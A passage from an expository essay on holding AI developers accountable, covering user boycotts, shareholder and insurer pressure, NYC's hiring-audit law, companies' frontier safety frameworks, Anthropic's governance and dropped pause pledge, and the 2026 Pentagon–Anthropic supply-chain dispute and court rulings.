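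The contract was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). At $20 a month per subscriber, OpenAI would have had to lose more than 800,000 paying customers for a year to give up as much revenue as the contract could bring in. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and losing them may even reduce the company's computing costs.

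The boycott's effect is also hard to separate from a decline that was already under way. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year before the boycott, mainly because competitors such as Google's Gemini had improved. According to TechRadar (2026), Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91 to 2.66 percent in April. The American Bazaar notes that by the time of Sensor Tower's 2026 industry report, ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users and Claude had 245 million. Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, had 662 million.

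Still, pressure from users and OpenAI's own staff probably helped bring about the limits on surveillance that the company soon added to the contract. The boycott may have mattered more to Anthropic, which had given up a large contract and immediately gained customers. Other developers could see that refusing a government's terms doesn't have to ruin a company.

### Investors, insurers and suppliers

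Shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but the result seldom binds management. In 2019, only 2.4 percent of votes at Amazon supported a proposal to stop selling facial recognition to governments, while 27.5 percent supported a milder proposal for an independent study of the risks. In 2024, 37.5 percent of votes at Apple supported a union federation's request for a report on how the company used AI. The last two results showed high support for proposals of this kind, but management opposed all three and none passed.

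Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders could not outvote him even if they all agreed. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the directors, and removing one against its wishes takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Because the nonprofit holds 26 percent, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to go against it. This lets the nonprofit's board protect a director from impatient investors, whether that director is cautious or reckless.

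Insurers have a more direct way to raise costs. In late 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A blanket exclusion makes AI more expensive for everybody and gives no developer a reason to be more careful than its competitors. To create that incentive, insurers would need to charge less for safer models, but so far they have few records of past losses on which to base prices.

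A campaign can change a company's behavior very quickly by putting pressure on a supplier the company depends on. In December 2020, a *New York Times* columnist described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments there, and days later Pornhub removed millions of videos from users it had not verified. The campaign had to persuade only two companies, but AI developers' chip and cloud suppliers would be harder to persuade because they earn far more from AI than the card companies earned from Pornhub.

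### Public hearings in Rajasthan

In the early 1990s, labourers on public works in the Indian state of Rajasthan often received less than the legal minimum wage. Officials told them the records showed they had not done enough work, but refused to let them see the records. The Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), an organisation of workers and small farmers, began to collect the wage lists and bills, at first with help from a sympathetic official. In December 1994, it held its first public hearing, in the village of Kot Kirana.

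The organisers read the entries aloud and asked the villagers whether they were true. Rob Jenkins and Anne Marie Goetz's *Accounts and Accountability* (1999) describes how people found their names on wage lists for sites where they had never worked, and heard bills for buildings they could see were unfinished. Many had suspected fraud for years, but a labourer who complained alone could be refused work on the next project. At the hearing, villagers learned in public what had happened to one another, and the officials had to answer a crowd. After some later hearings, village leaders paid money back.

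The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Those expectations weaken when people break the rule and nothing happens. A norm therefore constrains a powerful party only if people agree on what counts as breaking it, can see when someone does and are ready to respond. In Rajasthan, nobody disputed that claiming wages for a dead man was wrong. People could see from the records that it had happened, and the hearing brought together those who had lost money because of it.

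Officials in other districts saw the danger and refused to hand over their records. The MKSS responded in 1996 with a 40-day sit-in to demand a legal right to copies. Rajasthan passed an access to information law in 2000, and India passed a national one in 2005.

Hearings of this kind later became a routine part of India's rural employment programme, with mixed results. The economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen studied them in Andhra Pradesh and reported in 2014 that officials seldom faced serious punishment. Fraud shifted from wages, which villagers could check easily, to building materials, which were harder to check.

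AI developers have made public promises that could serve as similar lines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they manage the risks of their most advanced models. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a short safety report. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the promise. The delay was easy to see, but it was less clear whether Google had crossed a line, because it had labelled the first version "experimental" and the promise set no deadline for a report. The politicians asked for firm deadlines in future but had no penalty to threaten.

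### A statement before a share sale

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that publicised the statement, counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

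Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, points out that the statement's signatories make a strange alliance. They include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster progress. This breadth makes them hard to dismiss as a faction, but they would struggle to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

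In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety tied its announcement to Anthropic's share sale. The timing was well chosen, because a company most needs investors' confidence just before it sells them shares. Protesters also left messages outside Anthropic's headquarters, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026).

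Anthropic went ahead with the sale. Ten days after the statement, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion that was losing old allies in the safety movement. The statement may have lowered the share price a little, but even a 1 percent fall, worth $10 billion, would be impossible to distinguish from the ordinary movements of a new share.

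The signatories pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its safety pledges, including a commitment to pause that it dropped in February, which anyone could check. But they judged the company as a whole, and people disagree about what a safe AI company would look like. They also asked readers to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power" without telling investors or customers how. A pledge by pension funds not to buy shares until Anthropic restored its commitment to pause would have given the company something to negotiate over, though it would have attracted far fewer signatures.

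### Who pays the critics, and for whom they speak

Most of this work depends on donations, and donors prefer less contentious causes. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found programmes to teach people about AI in 106 of them but independent oversight bodies in only 28. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who heads a large foundation, partly blames funders like himself, who he writes have been slower to pay for audits, redress and groups "willing to challenge power directly".

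Criticising an AI developer can also be expensive. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the San Francisco Foundation. The company said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk or other rivals were funding their criticism. That is a fair question in a lawsuit with Musk, but a small charity may have to spend much of its budget on lawyers to answer it. The founder of the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits, told NBC News that the subpoena had made it practically impossible for the group to get insurance.

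AI companies are now major donors. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, and OpenAI had earlier set aside $50 million for nonprofits. A charity that hopes for a grant has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation and the company are joined "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The MKSS avoided this problem by refusing money from companies, governments and foreign donors. It relied on small gifts and paid its full-time workers about the minimum wage, which is too little to attract many machine learning engineers.

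Some campaigners have a much stronger claim to speak for the public than others. The unions that signed the petition to Bonta, such as the Teamsters, have members who can vote their leaders out. The foundations that signed, listed in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, answer to their trustees, and some got their money from technology fortunes. The people who signed the statement against Anthropic speak only for themselves, and a few run AI companies of their own.

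None of this makes their evidence wrong, and an official can check a claim about a charity's assets whoever makes it. It matters more when campaigners decide what to ask for. The villagers in Rajasthan wanted their own wages and could say when they had been paid. People whom an AI system has wrongly turned down for a job or loan could speak with the same authority, but they would struggle to find one another.

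## How assessments become a formality

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144 to protect job applicants from biased hiring software. Employers that use software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish the results. The law was the first of its kind, and a city department can fine employers that break it. In December 2025, two and a half years after enforcement began, the state's auditors concluded that the enforcement did not work.

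In 2021, Data & Society named three of the ways such arrangements fail. In actor-forum collapse, the party being judged controls the body judging it. A toothless forum is an outside body that can't make the actor change anything. In legal endogeneity, regulated companies come to define what counts as complying with the law. Any of these can happen without anyone lying, and an assessor can do careful work, report it truthfully and still change nothing.

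### How a true finding gets lost

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that advises patients, and an honest assessor finds that it misses one in ten heart attacks in women, twice the rate in men.

Under actor-forum collapse, the report goes to the executive who commissioned it and who also has to meet the launch date. The executive learns that a fix would take four months, decides that the chatbot is still better than no advice, and launches on time. That might be a reasonable decision, but nobody outside the company can question it because nobody outside has seen the report. Data & Society accepts that a company can separate the two roles internally, such as by appointing an ombudsman, but thinks the company must still answer to somebody outside.

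An assessment can become a formality when the body that reviews it has no power over the developer. Suppose a company sends its report on a chatbot to an independent panel of doctors, who urge it to wait, and the company launches on schedule anyway. The panel would have real power only if ignoring it had consequences, for example if hospitals refused to buy any chatbot it had criticised. Privacy impact assessments in the US government have a similar weakness. Federal agencies must carry them out and publish them when they launch or change a system that handles personal information, but no single body has authority over what the agency does next. Critics also worry that the results arrive too late to affect the design.

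Legal endogeneity takes longer. Suppose a new law requires "appropriate testing" of medical chatbots and leaves the details open. The company's lawyers settle on a test of average accuracy across all patients. The chatbot passes, and the assessor truthfully certifies that it passed. The result for women never comes up, because the test doesn't measure it. Other companies adopt the same test because it is cheap and the regulator has accepted it once. The regulator, which has few experts of its own, then recommends the test in its guidance. A few years later, a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care asks whether it ran that test.

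The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers had to do to prevent it, so they wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up complaints procedures. Edelman found that judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

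### What New York asks of employers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions in the city without a bias audit and notices to the people the tool assesses. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

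The audit compares how often the software favours people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and go on using the software without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

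The employer also decides, in practice, whether the law applies to it. The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, and the department's rules define this narrowly. Software counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies are left to apply this definition to themselves. Two employers could buy identical software, and one could escape the law by saying that its managers give the score and the interview equal weight, which an applicant has no way to check.

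Most employers rent the software from a vendor, and the law puts no duties on vendors. The auditor therefore often has to work without seeing the vendor's training data or how the software works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also don't specify whether the audit should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. The employer decides whether it needs an audit and hires the auditor.

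### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits as determined job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

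About 95 percent of employers had no visible audit, but the researchers explain that this doesn't show they were all breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private, or put it where nobody would find it. A missing notice can be innocent too, since an employer may send notices to applicants by email or post. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell the employers who are breaking the law from those who aren't.

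Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but, because of the law, not for jobs in New York. Counting published audits would not have revealed this effect of the law.

The audits that employers did publish were remarkably favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Perhaps the software really was that fair, but auditors told a companion study that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had published an audit with two ratios below 0.8 and had taken it down before the students began their search. (The researchers don't know why, and it may simply have stopped using the software.)

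Withholding a bad audit result can make financial sense. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help federal officials or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs far more. The students mostly sampled employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for warehouses or restaurants, but those employers would have the same incentive to hide a bad audit.

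### The city's check and the state's

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the results, which the Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and identified at least 17 potential breaches, which the department would have to establish.

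Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, since one that had ignored the law completely could not have been on the lists. Even so, the state auditors saw possible problems with the independence of the companies' auditors, the quality of their methods and how the results were published.

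The department relied mainly on complaints to find everyone else. State auditors tested this by calling the city's information line with complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had a workbook for investigating cases and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither in its reviews.

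In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and most of those who complained by telephone would apparently have been unsuccessful. A shortage of complaints therefore proves little, as does a missing audit. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to looking for unreported breaches, finding out why complaints were so rare, or fully investigating the cases the auditors had flagged.

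The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given the department more money, more staff, and a research division that can handle complex data. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions, pricing, and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring software. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine intends to rely heavily on existing laws, which include Local Law 144.

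More staff should mean better reviews of the audits that employers publish. But the law and its rules let employers decide whether they need an audit, and a larger budget doesn't change that. To get around this, investigators would have to ask employers that have published nothing how they use their software, and in 2025 the department declined to promise that kind of search.

### Why companies do the visible part

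*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a vendor can complete all its paperwork while doing little to prevent harm. In the model, a vendor selling an AI product to an organisation chooses how open to make the product to inspection and how much to spend on making it safer. Buyers insist on a minimum of openness, such as a set of standard documents. The vendor provides that minimum to win the sale but no more, because further openness costs money and increases the chance of a fine.

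A vendor benefits from spending on safety only to the extent that someone could prove its product did harm. The buyer could watch for harm, but once it has built its work around the product, it can't easily stop using it. Evidence against the vendor is then of little use to the buyer, so the buyer hardly looks for any.

In the model's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor takes no precautions, and society would gain by eliminating that risk.

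| Situation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching vendors is costly, with no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, with no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, with strong independent audits | 0% |

The vendor produces the same documents in all three situations, so a buyer could not tell from the paperwork which one applied. Under the same equations, audits of that strength would eliminate the harm even if switching remained costly. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, and real audits will never be perfect. In their model, liability for the harm itself is also useful because it gives the vendor a reason to prevent harm even when inspections are poor.

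### Councils and trusts that companies create

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. The members included a philosopher, a former senior diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. One of the other members withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

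The council would have had little power even if it had survived, because Google had picked its members, would have chosen what to show them, and had promised only to listen. The dispute was about who should sit on the council, but the way it ended showed that the council existed only as long as Google wanted it to, even though its members worked elsewhere and did not need Google's approval for their careers. Google's employees, who had no seats on the council, had more influence over its fate than its members did.

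Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a much more serious attempt. The company created it in 2023 and gave it the right, in stages, to elect a majority of the board of directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the written safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that only Anthropic clearly described an oversight body beyond its board. Under its policy, Anthropic sends the Trust reports on what its models can do and how it plans to contain them, and consults the Trust before changing the policy.

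But consultation leaves the decision with the company. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, the chief executive and another Anthropic official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a model has adequate safeguards. The trustees could respond to a bad decision by replacing directors, a real but slow and drastic power. Anthropic also chose the first trustees. When it announced the Trust, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is therefore partly outside the company, and it can change who runs Anthropic as long as the shareholders tolerate it. OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023 that a formal power over the chief executive may have little effect when staff and investors disagree with its use.

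### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to a policy of not training or releasing models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptably low. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, it would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it published a new version of the policy without that commitment.

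Anthropic's main reason was that pausing while other developers continued could make things worse. The least careful developers would set the pace, and a company that had paused would be less able to do safety research or influence others. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It replaced the pledge with a promise of regular public reports on risk and a set of safety goals. It also began to separate what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

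The argument about competitors is a serious one, because a developer that pauses alone is like a single buyer boycotting a dishonest seller. Stelling and colleagues also cite the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. A company that would have to stop work if it admitted a model was dangerous has a strong reason to find the model safe.

However, Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company's business, and Anthropic dropped this one as that was becoming true. Anthropic may have been right, but it decided for itself whether its reasons were good enough. It had to consult the Trust, and nobody outside the company could refuse the change. If releasing Anthropic from the pledge had been up to a regulator, Anthropic could have made the same case to somebody who didn't profit from accepting it.

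### Twelve safety frameworks

Anthropic's policy is one of the "frontier safety frameworks" in which AI companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions.

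Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the business AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Most companies could have done much better by copying their peers, since a company that matched the best practice among them on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap was widest in how companies make decisions, an area where other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

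Many of the commitments are too vague to break. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or will take measures "as appropriate". Some measure their risk against their competitors', so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their frameworks. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both replaced firm promises with weaker ones without clearly explaining why.

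| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | It "may" show outside teams fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Will update its safety cases after further testing | May update them "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee the framework | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

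Google DeepMind's new version also let the company justify releasing a model by showing that the model added little to the risk from competitors' models. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for publishing long explanations when it dropped its pause commitment.

They distinguish two purposes for a framework. It can help a company learn to manage risks that nobody fully understands, in which case it should be easy to revise. Or it can let outsiders hold the company to its commitments, which must then be specific enough to check. They conclude that the current frameworks suit experimentation better than accountability.

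The scores measure what companies have written, so a careless company with a well-drafted document might score higher than a careful one with a thin document. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. Neither point makes the frameworks a better means of accountability, because outsiders have only the documents to judge by.

### When a voluntary framework becomes law

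Defenders of voluntary assessments can reply that even if these are a formality now, they give lawmakers a starting point and companies practice for later legal requirements. On this view, a company that writes a framework has to hire people who can assess risks, and those people leave records that a regulator can later demand. Once one company has promised something, its competitors find it harder to argue that the same thing is impossible.

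The history partly supports them. Companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and by September 2025 the European Union's code of practice for advanced models and California's SB 53 required them. Legislators probably could not have moved so fast without existing documents to build on. They might still have acted without those documents, though, and Data & Society notes that the technology industry has long benefited from claiming that it can regulate itself.

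The consequences depended on who wrote the standard. Under SB 53, a developer writes the framework that it must follow, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a breach. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI, interpreting the framework it had written, denied this. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which may have been what it meant all along.

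This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises to have outsiders test every model can be fined for breaking that promise, while one that says it "may consider" outside tests can't be fined for skipping them. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping a pledge to pause. Letting companies decide what a legal duty contains encourages legal endogeneity, in which regulated companies shape what the law means.

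The European code is more demanding because it specifies what a framework must contain and developers submit theirs to the AI Office. The Office can object that a framework is inadequate or that a company has failed to follow it. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign still have to show another way that they comply with the AI Act. The skills and records that companies built up voluntarily are useful under both laws, but they put more pressure on a developer in Europe because an outside body can challenge the framework itself.

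### How to recognise a formality

Readers can learn a lot about an audit, a safety framework or an ethics council by asking a few questions.

| Question | Suggests a formality | Suggests a real check |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an assessment is due? | The company, by describing its own practices | The forum, or a test that outsiders can apply, such as the computing power used in training |
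| What follows from a bad result? | The company decides once it has seen the result | A rule set in advance, or a forum that can block or penalise |
| Do bad results become public? | Nearly all published results are good, and companies can withhold the rest | A register shows every assessment due, including those that are missing |
| Who can change the standard? | The company, at any time | The company needs somebody else's consent |
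| Does anyone repeat the work? | The forum files the documents | The forum retests a sample itself |
| What has the company changed as a result? | Its documents | A product that it altered, delayed or dropped |

The last question is the hardest for a company to answer with paperwork. If a company moved a release date or dropped a feature after a test, that is good evidence that somebody read the assessment and acted on it. A clean record is harder to interpret. New York's long run of good impact ratios, like the Bureau of Land Management's high approval rate for drilling permits, could mean that companies fixed their problems beforehand or that nobody looked hard. The best way to find out is to repeat some of the work, as the state's auditors did when they re-examined the 32 cases among which the city had found one problem.

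## Who holds the forum itself to account

New York City's consumer department could fine employers over biased hiring software but rarely looked for violations. The public found out because the State Comptroller audits city agencies. Any strong forum needs a similar outside check, because the forum can quietly stop using its power. It can also use that power for a purpose it wasn't granted for, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing in 2026.

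### Regulators that drift

Metcalf and colleagues ask why a forum would keep making demands of a developer year after year. A regulator can mostly avoid lawsuits and angry companies by being lenient. They argue that when a regulator and a developer deal only with each other, the regulator's standards inevitably move towards the developer's, a form of legal endogeneity. They therefore add a third party, the public, which holds the regulator to account. To do this, people need to be able to see the documents, object to them and go to court if the regulator accepts a poor assessment.

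A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over discrimination in Facebook's housing advertisements illustrates the problem. Meta paid a penalty and agreed to build a new advertising system under court supervision. But the people who had never been shown the advertisements gained no information about what had happened to them and no right to sue. If the department lost interest, they could do little about it.

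There is some evidence that regulators drift toward siding with those they oversee. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and ’t Hart, 2008) reports that Dutch agency boards tended to side with an agency's managers when the managers clashed with the minister. But drift is not inevitable. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 without a court ordering it to act. Drift is probably most likely where regulators and those they oversee meet often and in private.

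The proposal also assumes that a public will form. Metcalf and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Dewey's idea that people become a public when a shared problem brings them together, though it may take an expert to see the problem. People who live near a proposed gas well know where it is and who their neighbours are. But someone would have to find the job applicants rejected by a piece of software before they could form a public, and few organisations have the money to do that.

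The law is another obstacle, even for people who have standing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution wanted the US drug regulator to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had approved only for medical purposes. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to act against a possible violation. In Europe, a developer can appeal against a fine from the European Commission, but someone who thinks the Commission has been too lenient must normally show that its decision affects them individually, which hardly anyone can do.

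Developers can therefore challenge a regulator for being too strict, but almost nobody can challenge it for being too lenient. This could make even honest officials more lenient over time, because a regulator that wants to avoid losing in court mainly has to worry about lawsuits from developers.

### What happens when the public can sue

Environmental law largely avoids this problem because the agency has to make a decision that people can challenge, such as granting a permit. If the Bureau of Land Management had carelessly assessed Anadarko's gas wells, local ranchers could have objected during the comment period and then sued the Bureau after it approved the wells.

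The judge would ask whether the Bureau had studied the effects seriously and considered the objections, not whether drilling was a good idea. If it hadn't, the judge could cancel the permit and make the Bureau repeat the work, after which it could approve the same wells. Even so, officials who expect a judge to read an assessment have a good reason to do it properly. Metcalf and colleagues say that the main value of access to courts is the minimum standard it sets, since opponents will never contest most decisions.

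These checks cause delay. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality calculated in 2020 that full environmental impact statements had recently taken four and a half years on average, though most projects need only a much shorter review. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the agency's review and the end of the case, and the agencies won about 80 percent of the cases. These were the most stubborn disputes, and nobody can count the bad projects that the threat of a lawsuit prevented. Still, many of the delayed projects eventually went ahead with the same approval.

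The people who sue may not represent the public well, either. Residents sued under California's environmental review law to stop the University of California from building housing for about 1,100 students in Berkeley. In 2023, a state court blocked the project, partly because the university had not assessed how noisy the students would be. The legislature changed the law within months, and the university won in 2024. Congress has also set a two-year limit for federal impact statements, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to the agencies that write them.

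A four-year case would be useless for AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year. AI models also usually have no permit that the public could challenge. A legislature could create a similar decision to challenge by requiring the regulator to accept or reject each developer's safety framework in writing and publish its reasons. It could give the public two months to sue and let the model stay on the market during the case, unless a judge saw an urgent danger. The public could then challenge a lenient decision, and a weak lawsuit would cause little delay.

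### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop it, so it relied entirely on the contract to prevent these uses.

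In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because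 one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He was ordering the kind of joint boycott that Hadfield and Weingast describe. Read literally, his order would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

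### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in San Francisco, and three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the other.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
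| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin found the Pentagon's evidence weak. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic could tamper with Claude in the middle of a military operation. But neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

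The government's behaviour made this hard to believe. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Weeks later, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its next model, Mythos. Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

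The Pentagon's case is stronger than this record suggests. An elected government decides how the country fights, and nobody elected Amodei. Michael also said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission, in real time, whenever it needed an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably object to that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, and filed a brief on the Pentagon's side.

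In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas concluded from the order of events that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because of its refusal to agree in negotiations, not because of its criticism. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

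This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a much weaker one of why a boot supplier should stop using it. The Washington court was reviewing only Claude's removal from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also had to consider the wider boycott. Each court may therefore have been right about part of what the Pentagon did, though they clearly disagreed about its motives.

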